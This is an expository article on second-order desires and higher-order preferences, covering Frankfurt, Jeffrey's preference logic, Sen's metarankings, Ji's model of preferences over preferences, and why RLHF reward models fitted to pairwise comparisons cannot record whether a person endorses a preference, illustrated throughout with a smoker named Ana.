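# Second-order desires and higher-order preferences in formal models of value

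## Desires about desires and what a value model records

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Someone who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, which is a desire about the world or about what to do. If they also want not to want the cigarette, they have a second-order desire. Preferences have levels too, since someone can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer not to have that preference. Philosophers use the distinction mainly to explain free will, self-government and what makes something a person.

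Economists and computer scientists describe what people want by giving each outcome a score. A value model is any formal object that does this, such as a utility function in an economics textbook or a neural network that grades a chatbot's answers. Desires about desires fit awkwardly into such a model, because it normally holds one score per outcome, and a smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes seems to need two.

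### First-order desires, second-order desires and the will

Most of the philosophical vocabulary comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt argued that the structure of the will, rather than the power of reason, distinguishes persons from other creatures that have motives and make choices.

Frankfurt deliberately uses "want" loosely. A woman can want to smoke without feeling any urge, without knowing that she wants to, or while wanting something else much more. So she can want to smoke and still not do it. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves someone all the way to action. Even a desire that someone firmly intends to act on may not become their will, since a stronger desire can override it when the time comes.

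A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might put it out of his own reach before the craving starts. He may not desire the drug yet, so a second-order desire does not imply the first-order desire it is about.

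The more familiar case is what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. Suppose a man wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. He must already have some desire to concentrate, since otherwise he would have no such desire to be moved by, but that desire may not prevail.

Frankfurt distinguishes persons by their second-order volitions, not by second-order desires in general. He calls an agent with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He counts very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and allows that adults sometimes act wantonly. A wanton can deliberate carefully about how to get what it wants, but it has no view about which of its desires should move it to act.

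Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physiology and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and fights it by every available means, but always fails. This addict has two first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain, and a second-order volition in favor of refraining. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires but does not care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade.

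None of the three addicts has a free will in Frankfurt's sense, which requires being free to have the will one wants. But Frankfurt argues that the willing addict does take the drug freely, because the desire that moves this addict is also the one the addict wants to act on. Later writers tend to say that, having considered the craving, the willing addict endorses it and the unwilling addict disowns it.

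Frankfurt considers second-order volitions evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. They need not be moral, and a person can form them capriciously, with no serious thought, so he does not treat the second level as wiser than the first. The theory also allows desires about second-order desires, and so on to higher levels. Frankfurt held that a decisive commitment to one desire ends the series. His later work appeals to what a person cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) discusses this work alongside rival accounts.

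Second-order desires also differ from long-term desires. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort human preferences into layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The identity layer includes higher-order preferences about which motives should govern action. The other layers can conflict without involving any second-order desire. A dieter who wants both cake and a healthy old age has two first-order desires, since both are about the world. If the dieter also wishes not to want the cake, that wish is a second-order desire.

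### Preference relations, utility and reward

The basic object in formal models of value is a preference relation, which records, for each pair of options, whether the person considers one at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. This distinguishes them from claims about what is objectively better and from choices, which are actions rather than states of mind.

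Theorists usually impose two conditions on the relation. Completeness requires that any two options be ranked, even if they tie. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. People can violate both. Transitivity fails, for example, when someone compares a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. They can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next, yet they clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

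If a person's preference relation over a finite set of options is complete and transitive, a utility function can represent it by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Used this way, the numbers show only how the person ranks the options, so scores of 10 and 6 give the same information as scores of 2 and 1.

A preference order alone is too coarse to represent some of the desires Frankfurt describes. The physician ranks abstaining above taking the drug, and he wants a stronger desire for the drug, but not one strong enough to change that ranking. Since the ranking would be the same in the state he wishes for, a purely ordinal record would not distinguish his wish from having no wish.

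Decision theorists use preferences over lotteries to give the gaps between scores a meaning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if these preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. Suppose coffee scores 9, tea 5 and water 1. The drinker is then indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss between coffee and water, because the toss has an average score of 5. The zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but it now makes sense to say that one gap is twice as large as another.

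A reward function scores each action in each situation, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of those scores. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from utility instead and defines the reward for a step as the change in utility from adding that step to the history so far. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a reward function cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise unless the description of each situation includes the relevant past. For a single choice, such as whether to smoke the cigarette on offer, reward and utility are equivalent.

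### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Engineers can't observe a person's reward function directly, so they estimate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots and other systems on people's judgments, they collect comparisons that each contain a prompt, the response a human judge preferred, and the response the judge rejected. They then fit a reward model, usually a large neural network that outputs a single number, so that preferred responses tend to score higher. Finally, they train the system to produce responses that score highly.

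The link between scores and comparisons is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a picture of a noisy chooser. The chooser has a true reward $r$ for each option but perceives it with a random error added, and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

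$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that $a$ is preferred is one half, and it approaches 1 as $a$'s reward rises relative to the other. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) emphasises that only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding 100 to every reward therefore changes no prediction. Zeng and colleagues note that this makes the best-fitting rewards non-unique until someone fixes the reward of a reference option.

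Researchers who work with these models generally don't treat them as a theory of human value. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), using the formula doesn't imply that human values really are single numbers; the score stands for whatever the judge used to make the comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, so a judge may, for instance, reward confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

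Each record holds a situation, the option the judge chose and the one the judge rejected. The fitted model holds one score for each option in each situation. Neither shows whether the judge endorsed the preference behind the choice, disowned it or had never considered it, so second-order desires are left out. This problem is separate from noise or haste, and more data of the same form would not fix it because those records would also lack this information.

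Machine-learning papers sometimes use "second-order preference" in a different sense. In *ResponseRank* (2025), it means a preference over comparisons, such as preferring A to B more strongly than C to D, with quick answers serving as evidence of a strong preference. This measures how much someone wants a thing, but not whether they want to want it.

### Ana's two rankings

Suppose Ana, a smoker, is deciding whether to have a cigarette. Smoking scores 10 and abstaining scores 6 according to her current desires. She wishes she ranked them the other way, with smoking at 2 and abstaining at 8.

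| | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana now wants | 10 | 6 |
| The ranking Ana wishes she had | 2 | 8 |

The 6 in the top row shows that Ana, like the unwilling addict, has some first-order desire to abstain, though it is weaker than the craving. Her second-order attitude is separate and appears only in the bottom row. She wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves her, so she has a second-order volition rather than just curiosity like the physician's.

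Under the formula, the top row's gap of 4 means that Ana smokes about 98 times in 100. The bottom row has a gap of 6 the other way, so a person who chose by it would smoke about once in 400 times. Two other smokers could have the same top row as Ana, one who is glad to have the craving and one who has never thought about it. Ana and these two are Frankfurt's unwilling, willing and wanton addicts, respectively. All three choose alike, so a reward model fitted to their choices between smoking and abstaining gives them the same scores.

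Asking Ana for her judgment instead of watching her smoke does not by itself fix this. Suppose she compares the two options many times for a questionnaire, answering half the time from the craving and half from the ranking she wishes she had. Smoking then wins about 49 percent of the comparisons, and the fitted scores are almost equal. Someone who didn't care whether she smoked would produce the same result.

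Ana's scores for smoking and abstaining don't determine whether she would take a pill that removes her craving. Another smoker could reach the same 10 and 6 because cigarettes are expensive, with no wish to be different. An economist could reply that the scores leave nothing out, since some authors hold that "preference" in economics always means total preference, with every consideration already counted. On that reading, Ana's dislike of her craving may already be included in her scores, but they still don't distinguish her from the other smoker.

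Part of the difficulty is that "preference" can mean several things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list a disposition to choose, a subjective liking and an all-things-considered judgment. They call the concept "thin" because it keeps the ordering but drops the reasons behind it. For many choices the three match, and leaving out the reasons does no harm. But Ana is disposed to choose the cigarette even though she may well judge, all things considered, that she should not.

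Ana's case leaves three questions open. The first is how to represent both rows. A single utility function might hold them if its outcomes include facts about what Ana wants, or the formalism might need a second ranking, or a ranking of rankings. The second is which row should count when someone acts on her behalf. We can't assume it is the bottom row, because a person can form second-order volitions on a whim, and adding the rows assumes that a point in one is worth a point in the other, which nothing so far establishes. The third is how an observer could find out that the bottom row exists, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that behaviour alone cannot even rule out that a person is acting to frustrate her own preferences.

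## Jeffrey's logic of preferring a preference

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey fit both of Ana's attitudes into a single preference relation. In *Preference among Preferences* (1974), he treated a preference as one more thing a person can prefer to something else. His example is a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits Jeffrey with the first formal illustration of such a case.

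### Preferences as propositions

People rank lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but in Jeffrey's they rank propositions, which are claims that can be true or false, such as "Ana smokes tonight". Preferring one proposition to another means, roughly, that the first would be better news if true. "Ana prefers abstaining to smoking" is also a proposition, so Ana can welcome or regret it even though it describes her own state of mind.

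Jeffrey wrote preferences with a connective, "pref", that joins two sentences into a third, much as "if" does. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, compares it to the symbol logicians use for strict implication. Let $S$ stand for "Ana smokes tonight" and $A$ for "Ana abstains tonight". Her state is then

$$S \text{ pref } A$$

$$(A \text{ pref } S) \text{ pref } (S \text{ pref } A)$$

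The two formulas are consistent, even though $A$ comes before $S$ inside the second. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) regard it as part of the meaning of strict preference that nobody prefers both $S$ to $A$ and $A$ to $S$, but Ana doesn't do that. The second formula means only that she would prefer it to be true that she preferred abstaining, just as someone can prefer rain to sunshine on a dry day.

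### The desirability rule

Jeffrey's theory gives each proposition a probability and a desirability, which is a number for how good it would be if the proposition were true. One rule connects them. If $X$ and $Y$ cannot both be true, and at least one has some chance of being true, then

$$des(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{prob(X)\,des(X) + prob(Y)\,des(Y)}{prob(X) + prob(Y)}$$

So the desirability of "$X$ or $Y$" is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by probability. If Ana is three times as likely to smoke as to abstain, the desirability of "Ana smokes or abstains" is three quarters of 10 plus one quarter of 6, or 9. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, whose work supplied the theory's foundations, started from a condition on the ranking alone. He described it in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk at a symposium for Jeffrey (Bolker 1998): if someone prefers one of two incompatible propositions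 to the other, "one or the other" must rank between them. Ranking propositions by expected value is the standard way to satisfy this condition.

The rule makes it possible to check that Ana's state is consistent. "Ana smokes" can come true in two ways, with her preferring to smoke or with her preferring to abstain, and so can "Ana abstains". Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and have these desirabilities:

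| | Ana smokes | Ana abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking | 8 | 4 |
| She prefers abstaining | 12 | 8 |

Averaging down the columns gives 10 for smoking and 6 for abstaining, as before. Averaging along the rows gives 6 for preferring to smoke and 10 for preferring to abstain. So Ana prefers smoking but also prefers preferring to abstain, which violates no axiom of the theory.

The four numbers also show whether a smoker cares which preference they have, which the original two don't. Another smoker might have 10 and 6 in both rows, which gives the same 10 for smoking and 6 for abstaining as Ana. Both rows average 8, so this smoker is indifferent between the two preferences. A pill that changed the preference without changing the odds of smoking would be worth 4 points to Ana and nothing to the other smoker.

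Ana has to be a little unsure which she prefers. If she were certain that she prefers smoking, the proposition that she prefers abstaining would have probability zero, and the rule would not assign it a desirability. The preferences in the table are easiest to read as ones she might have later this evening.

### Third and higher orders

Since "pref" turns two sentences into a new sentence, "pref" can also be applied to that new sentence. The second formula above is itself a proposition, and Ana can be glad or sorry that it is true. She might find that disapproving of her craving only spoils her cigarettes, and wish she could smoke without minding. That would be a third-order preference. The theory allows for this without any additions, though the table gets bigger. If we ignore indifference, a model needs two cases for what Ana does, four once it includes what she prefers, and eight once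 it includes what she prefers to prefer.

*Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) describes a later logic that Osherson and Weinstein formulated in 2012, with the same nesting as Jeffrey's. Its preference symbol joins any two formulas into another formula, so preferences have no highest order. To compare two propositions, a person imagines a situation in which the first is true and little else has changed, does the same for the second, and asks which situation has more utility. Jeffrey instead averages over every way a proposition could be true. This difference matters for the objection below.

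People probably form far fewer orders of preference than the notation allows. The forum post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who thinks three levels above the first is a realistic limit for most people outside social matters. His example is also a smoker, John, who prefers his preference to prefer not to smoke over his preference for smoking. Stanovich suggests that a third-order judgment like this can help someone resolve a conflict between lower-order preferences.

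*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) uses preferences about preferences to guide which preferences a person gives up when they conflict. It adapts a standard theory of belief revision and cites Jeffrey's work on weakness of will among its examples of such conflicts. Suppose Ana ranks smoking above chewing gum and gum above abstaining, and then comes to prefer abstaining to smoking. She can't keep both old comparisons, because together they put smoking above abstaining. On this approach, she also ranks the comparisons themselves, and that ranking guides which one she gives up. The ranking covers single comparisons, as in Jeffrey's example, whereas Amartya Sen proposed ranking complete preference orderings.

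### Why a rational smoker might have to prefer her craving

In the table above, Ana is as likely to smoke when she prefers abstaining as when she prefers smoking. Usually, though, preferences affect what people do. Strohmaier and Messerli take them to be mental states that cause choices, so that someone who prefers one musician to another will play the preferred musician's music when given the option.

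Alejandro Pérez Carballo argues in *Rationality and Second-Order Preferences* (2018) that Jeffrey's model of the unwilling addict fails. He concludes that, given some plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has.

A conclusion like this follows from Ana's numbers if she will act on whichever preference she has, judges the results by her present scale, and cares about having a preference only because of what it leads her to do. She will smoke and get 10 if she goes on preferring to smoke, but abstain and get 6 if she comes to prefer abstaining. The new preference would leave her 4 points worse off on her present scale, so she should prefer to keep the old one.

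This reasoning applies beyond the cigarette example. If someone came to prefer an option they now rank lower, they would choose it, and that choice would be worse by their present ranking. Changing a preference therefore looks like handing the decision to someone with worse taste. At best, the new preference would make no difference, for instance because the choice never comes up.

Weak willpower doesn't change the result for Ana either. Suppose she acts on her preference only nine times in ten. Preferring to smoke is then worth 9.6 on average and preferring to abstain 6.4. The gap is narrower, but preferring to smoke still ranks higher.

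Ji describes an older proposal that reaches a similar result in a different way. In Sören Halldén's *The Foundations of Decision Logic* (1980), the value of preferring one thing to another is the difference in utility between them. Halldén imagined a patient about to have brain surgery who will lose the ability either to tell water from gasoline or to tell orange juice from grape juice. The patient would obviously keep the preference for water over gasoline, because much more depends on it. By this rule, Ana's preference for smoking is worth 4 points. The rule assigns no value to the opposite preference, because it covers only preferences a person already has. Ji objects that Halldén thereby treats those preferences as already ideal.

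### Valuing a preference for itself

The easiest of the three assumptions to give up is that a preference matters only through what it leads someone to do. Ana may want to be rid of her craving because it is unpleasant on evenings when there are no cigarettes in the house, but people want to be rid of hay fever for the same kind of reason. To describe the unwilling addict, the defender has to let Ana care about which desires move her, apart from any discomfort they cause.

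In the earlier table Ana's best case, worth 12, is the one where she prefers to abstain and smokes anyway. That can't be what someone with a second-order volition to abstain is hoping for, so the extra value should go to the case where she prefers to abstain and does. Suppose it is worth 5 points. Suppose too that Ana is 90 percent sure that she will prefer smoking tonight, and that she acts on her preference nine times in ten:

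| Case | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking and smokes | 0.81 | 10 |
| Prefers smoking but abstains | 0.09 | 6 |
| Prefers abstaining but smokes | 0.01 | 10 |
| Prefers abstaining and abstains | 0.09 | 11 |

By Jeffrey's rule, smoking has a desirability of 10 and abstaining 8.5, so she still prefers smoking. Preferring to smoke has a desirability of 9.6 and preferring to abstain 10.9, so she would rather prefer to abstain. Both formulas are true again, and this time her preference strongly affects what she does.

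The extra value has to be between about 3.6 and 8 points. Below that range, Ana prefers having her craving, even though she dislikes it to some degree. Above it, abstaining becomes better news than smoking, so she no longer prefers to smoke.

The reply also works only if Ana sometimes acts against her preference. An occasional lapse is enough to distinguish "Ana smokes" from "Ana prefers smoking", but if she always acted on her preference, the two would be true in exactly the same cases, and Jeffrey's rule would give them the same desirability. The same would be true of abstaining and preferring to abstain. Ana could not then rank smoking above abstaining while ranking a preference for abstaining above a preference for smoking, however much she cared about her motives.

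Osherson and Weinstein's method of comparison avoids this problem. When Ana imagines abstaining with little else changed, she can imagine that she still craves a cigarette, a situation worth 6. When she imagines preferring to abstain, she can imagine that she then abstains, a situation worth 11. Her actual situation is worth 10. She therefore prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather prefer abstaining, even if she never slips. However, this result depends on what she holds fixed when she imagines each change, and "little else changed" doesn't specify that.

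The new table has a deeper problem. Ana's favourite case is abstaining because she prefers to, and she ranks smoking higher only because, if she does abstain tonight, she is as likely as not to do it grudgingly. Someone could fairly object that this Ana has no conflict between levels, since she has one coherent ranking of evenings, described in enough detail to include her motives. Some theorists would not see this as a problem. Ji mentions Donald Bruckner's view that second-order preferences belong in the analysis of first-order ones. But the model was meant to represent a person at odds with her own preference, and the new table doesn't do that.

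### Judging by a different scale

The defender can instead deny that Ana must judge a new preference by her present ranking. Abstaining scores 8 and smoking 2 on the ranking she wishes she had. A preference that makes her abstain is therefore better by that ranking.

Ji's model keeps the two scales apart from the start. It has two roles, Bob, who chooses, and Amy, who judges Bob's preferences, and one person can play both. "Preferring a preference" here means preferring to behave as if one held it. Amy evaluates the choice of an option $x$ from a menu $M$, which is the set of options available, by the formula

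$$V(x, M) = v(x) - v(r(M))$$

where $v$ is the ranking she thinks Bob ought to have and $r(M)$ is an option on the menu that serves as a standard of comparison.

Suppose $v$ is the ranking Ana wishes she had. If the standard is the worst option, smoking, then abstaining scores 6 and smoking 0, so she can be proud of refusing a cigarette. If the standard is the best option, abstaining scores 0 and smoking −6, so she can only feel guilty. Abstaining beats smoking by 6 points under both standards, so the choice of standard matters only when the menu changes. With no cigarettes available, abstaining scores 0 because she has nothing to refuse. Under the first standard, Ana would therefore rather have cigarettes within reach and turn them down. Under the second, she gains nothing by having them there and risks smoking.

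Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, concludes that choices from a fixed menu cannot distinguish a second-order preference from an ordinary one. Jeffrey's smoker, who only ever chooses between smoking and abstaining, is therefore a poor test case. Ji then identifies the evaluator's preference over outcomes separately from the second-order preference.

Ji's model has two drawbacks as an answer to Pérez Carballo, though Ji doesn't present it as one. First, it concerns behaviour, so a smoker who abstains but still wants to smoke gets the same score as one who has lost the desire. Ji acknowledges that this differs from a second-order desire, which is about a person's state of mind. The model also can't represent Frankfurt's physician, who wanted to have the craving but not to act on it. Second, the model needs two scales for one person, while Jeffrey's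 theory needed only one.

González de Prado's *Akrasia and the Desire to Become Someone Else* (2020) offers a more psychological version of the same idea. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment. In his example, someone has promised a flatmate to stay in and sort out the bills, and judges that staying in is right, but goes to the cinema anyway. He thinks her judgment reflects the motives of the person she wants to become, while her behaviour reflects who she still is. Becoming that person takes time. Someone who thinks they should be vegetarian but keeps eating meat can start by going to talks on vegetarianism or looking into conditions on farms. Similarly, Ana's wish can lead her to take steps against her craving long before it stops her smoking.

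González de Prado cites Pérez Carballo only in a footnote and doesn't take up his argument, but he does question how much its appeal to rationality should worry anyone. He accepts that akratic people are irrational, since they fail to respond to what they themselves see as the better reasons. He wants to explain how ordinary people get into this state, not to show that it is rational. A defender of Jeffrey could say the same about the unwilling addict, and accept Pérez Carballo's conclusion about minimally rational agents while denying that Ana is one. But Jeffrey's desirabilities describe someone whose preferences already satisfy his axioms. If Ana's preferences don't, the theory needs another way to interpret her desirabilities.

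## Ranking whole preference rankings

Jeffrey used one ranking for everything, including a person's own preferences. The economist Amartya Sen instead ranked several complete rankings of the same options, and called the result a metaranking. He set out the idea in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) and returned to it in *Rational Fools* (1977), a critique of how economists describe people.

### One person, several rankings

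Economists often say that someone who chooses one thing over another "reveals" a preference for it, and they define the person's utility as a number that is higher for the chosen thing. Sen objected that this definition makes anyone with consistent choices a maximiser of their own utility, whether they are an egoist or a "raving altruist". In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that economists expect a single ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool".

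Sen distinguished four rankings of a person's possible actions. The first orders them by the person's welfare, including any pleasure or distress they feel because of how other people fare. The second orders them by "isolated" self-interest, which leaves those feelings out. The third is the order the person follows in practice, if their choices are consistent enough to yield one. The fourth is the ranking that is "most moral" under a given moral outlook, and it may coincide with any of the other three or with none.

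Suppose Ana wants to smoke while driving her asthmatic sister home. Smoking at once is best for her isolated self-interest. Opening the window first is best for her welfare, because her sister's coughing would otherwise spoil the cigarette. She actually waits until the next stop. The ranking she considers most moral puts not smoking at all first, since even the smell on her clothes can set off an attack.

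In Ana's case all four rankings differ, and a metaranking puts them in order. In Sen's illustration, the most moral ranking comes first, then the one the person acts on, then welfare, then isolated self-interest. A model that recorded only the top ranking would show that Ana falls short of it, but not that she acts more morally than if she had pursued her own welfare. Sen thought most people fall short somewhere, so he wanted the lower positions recorded too. He also allowed metarankings unrelated to morality, such as one that reflects a smoker's wish to enjoy smoking less.

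He applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Say Ana shares a flat with Leo, who also smokes. Each would most like to smoke indoors while the other goes outside. Second best is that both go outside, third is that both smoke indoors, and worst is to go outside while the other smokes indoors. So both smoke indoors and get their third choice.

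Sen compared this ranking with two others. Someone with an "assurance" ranking goes outside as long as the other person does too, and someone with an "other-regarding" ranking goes outside regardless. If Ana and Leo both act as if they were other-regarding, each gets the second choice on their actual ranking instead of the third. Acting on the assurance ranking has the same effect if each trusts the other. Sen's moral metaranking puts the other-regarding ranking first and the selfish one last. Ana doesn't have to start enjoying the cold to act on a ranking other than her own. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, reads Sen as denying that an agent who makes such choices must have some further goal of their own.

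The flat example also shows a limit to the argument that a rational smoker must prefer having her craving. On that argument, Ana can't do better by her present ranking if she acquires a different one. This holds if she changes alone, because Leo will then smoke indoors and she will get her worst outcome. But if both change, both do better by their present rankings. She can therefore coherently wish that they both had different preferences, even if she cares only about what the preferences lead to.

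### What a metaranking leaves open

Three options can be ranked in 6 ways without ties, four in 24, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Nobody has a view on all of these rankings. Sen didn't require a metaranking to be complete and expected many to have gaps.

In *Reason and Justice*, a later discussion of rankings in general, Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which has no option ranked above it. A ranking with gaps can have several maximal options and no optimal one. Ana might wish she had either of two rankings, abstaining first, then gum, then smoking, or gum first, then abstaining, then smoking, and have no view about which would be better. In that case "the ranking Ana wishes she had" doesn't pick out a single ranking, and the bottom row of her original table has no definite numbers.

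A metaranking also doesn't settle which ranking a person acts on. In the car, Ana uses her metaranking only to judge what she does, and she might spend years waiting for the next stop to smoke while thinking that she should not smoke on the journey at all. In the flat it could guide her, since it gives her a reason to act as if she had a ranking she lacks. Sen offered the metaranking as a structure in which people could state different theories of behaviour. Choices show at most the ranking a person acts on, and Sen was explicit that a metaranking needs more information than choices supply.

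### Recovering meta-preferences from choices

In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) asks how much we can still learn from people's choices once we accept Sen's criticism. He wanted a foundation for indices of poverty and welfare that did not assume people always maximise their own utility.

He gives each person a self-centred ranking and a "reasoned" one, which they reach by setting aside their own circumstances and share with other members of some group. He identifies the reasoned ranking with Sen's metaranking, but it is not strictly a metaranking, because it ranks ordinary options, as the self-centred ranking does, and there is no ranking of the two rankings.

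Under the standard rule, if someone chooses $x$ and turns down $y$, they do not prefer $y$. Silva-Leander's version covers both rankings. If a person takes only $x$, then neither ranking strictly favours $y$ and at least one strictly favours $x$. An observer can't tell which one, so Silva-Leander gives both rankings the same probability of strictly favouring $x$, which must be at least one half because at least one of them does. He also assumes that this probability is the same for everybody, so that no one counts as more selfish than anyone else in advance.

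The rule depends on what people do when their two rankings conflict. In Silva-Leander's illustration, they choose both options. That makes sense for someone filling a shopping basket, but Ana can't both smoke and abstain. If we treat the ranking she wishes she had as her reasoned one and then see her smoke, the rule implies that neither of her rankings favours abstaining, so it excludes the unwilling addict by assumption. Silva-Leander grants that other links between motives and choices are plausible, and his negative point, that several pairs of rankings fit the same choice, holds under many of them. But his positive inferences need a particular link, and we can't tell from the choices which link is right.

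It may help to observe a person in two states of mind. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (2026) models a person with a "Now" ranking and a "Hereafter" ranking, and an observer who sees both her ordinary choices and those she makes with the full horizon in view. If the choices in one mode are consistent enough, they determine exactly one ranking for that mode. An observer could then find that Ana ordinarily ranks smoking first but ranks abstaining first when she deliberates fully. But the model doesn't require her reflective choices to follow the Hereafter ranking, so they may still be a compromise.

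### Judging a choice by what it gave up

Ji's model starts from a judge who already has a view about which preferences are good. As before, choosing $x$ from the menu $M$ is worth $V(x, M) = v(x) - v(r(M))$, where $v$ is the ideal ranking and $r(M)$ is the standard of comparison. The formula follows from the usual axioms of expected utility plus one that Ji calls Relativity, which requires that for any two menus, the judge values some choice from one as much as some choice from the other. A choice may be a gamble over the listed options.

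Ji motivates Relativity with an investor looking for a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took \$10 when the alternative was nothing. Another took \$20 when they could have had \$30. The second ended up with more, but the first is the better prospect. If Relativity failed, every choice from one menu could beat every choice from another, and the judge would just be favouring the menu with better options. The axiom also makes all choices from one-option menus equally good, because the chooser gave nothing up. These choices have a value of zero, and $r(M)$ is the option whose choice is worth the same as having no choice.

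Ji calls the judge's attitude pure paternalism when the standard is the best available option, which allows only guilt, and pure libertarianism when it is the worst, which allows only pride. The two attitudes can disagree about who deserves praise. For example, a parent might value homework at 10, playing outside at 2 and television at 0. One child can do homework or watch television, and does homework 55 percent of the time. The other can play outside or watch television, and always plays outside. Pure paternalism favors the second child, who always chooses the best available option, while pure libertarianism favors the first, whose choices are on average further above the worst option.

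| Standard of comparison | Child who often does homework | Child who always plays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Best option available | −4.5 | 0 |
| Worst option available | 5.5 | 2 |
| Halfway between them | 0.5 | 1 |

Both children are judged against the same ideal ranking, so the disagreement comes entirely from the standard. People usually take pride in hard choices but not in obvious ones, such as choosing clean water over dirty water. The first standard rules out pride altogether, while the other two allow it even for choosing clean water. Ji therefore proposes another standard, which depends on what the judge expects to tempt the chooser. Under this standard, someone who divides money equally when they could have kept more for themselves can be proud of it. If the menu also includes an option that gives both people more than either of those divisions, the pride disappears, because taking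 that option is no sacrifice. A person who cared enough about the pride would prefer a menu without the better option.

### A score for each ranking

So far the model evaluates single choices. On a fixed menu of three options, two rankings with the same favourite count as equally good, however they order the other two. To compare whole rankings, Ji imagines that the chooser will face a pair of options drawn uniformly at random and must plan a choice for every possible pair. This plan reveals the complete ranking. The standard $r$ makes no difference because the random menu is the same for every ranking. A ranking's score is therefore the sum of the $v$-values of the options chosen under it.

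Let Ana's ideal values be 3 for abstaining ($x$), 2 for gum ($y$) and 1 for smoking ($z$):

| Ranking, best first | $x$ or $y$ | $x$ or $z$ | $y$ or $z$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xyz$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| $xzy$ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| $yxz$ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| $yzx$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| $zxy$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $zyx$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Ana needed only three numbers to produce this complete metaranking. For each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order, it loses the difference between the two ideal values. The ranking $xzy$ reverses gum and smoking and loses 1 point. Her present ranking, $zyx$, reverses all three pairs and loses 4. The metaranking also depends on the sizes of the gaps. If gum's ideal value were only 1.5, $xzy$ would lose 0.5 points for reversing gum and smoking, and $yxz$ would lose 1.5 for reversing abstaining and gum, so the two would no longer tie.

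Because the scores depend only on pairs of options, they can miss differences in what Ana would choose from all three. She would chew gum under $yzx$ and smoke under $zxy$, yet both rankings score 5. Someone indifferent among abstaining, gum and smoking scores 8, the same as someone who fully shares Ana's ideal ranking, because Ji lets the ideal break ties. Ji discusses relaxing this tie-breaking assumption for judges who specifically want or don't want someone to be indifferent.

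Some metarankings also can't be represented by a score that sums over pairs of options. Ana might most want to have the ranking $xyz$, which puts abstaining first. Failing that, she might want to be a contented smoker with the ranking $zyx$, which puts smoking first and abstaining last, because she can't stand half measures. Sen's structure allows this metaranking, but if $xyz$ alone has the highest sum, $zyx$ must have the lowest, whatever values she gives the options.

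### Why a fixed menu hides the second level

With a fixed menu, $v(r(M))$ is a constant. Subtracting it from every option's value leaves their order unchanged, so a person who maximises $V$ behaves exactly like someone with ordinary preferences $v$ over the outcomes. In Ji's 2026 version, the judge cares about outcomes too. The 2025 paper already has such an extension, in which the value of a choice is $u(x) + v(x) - v(r(M))$, where $u$ ranks outcomes. A person's choices from a fixed menu then show only how they rank options by $u + v$.

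Suppose Ana's present ranking, $u$, gives smoking 10 and abstaining 6. Her ideal, counted at half its original size, adds 1 to smoking and 4 to abstaining, for totals of 11 and 10. At full size, the ideal would outweigh the craving and she would abstain. Another smoker has no ideal and values smoking at 11 and abstaining at 10, so both people smoke.

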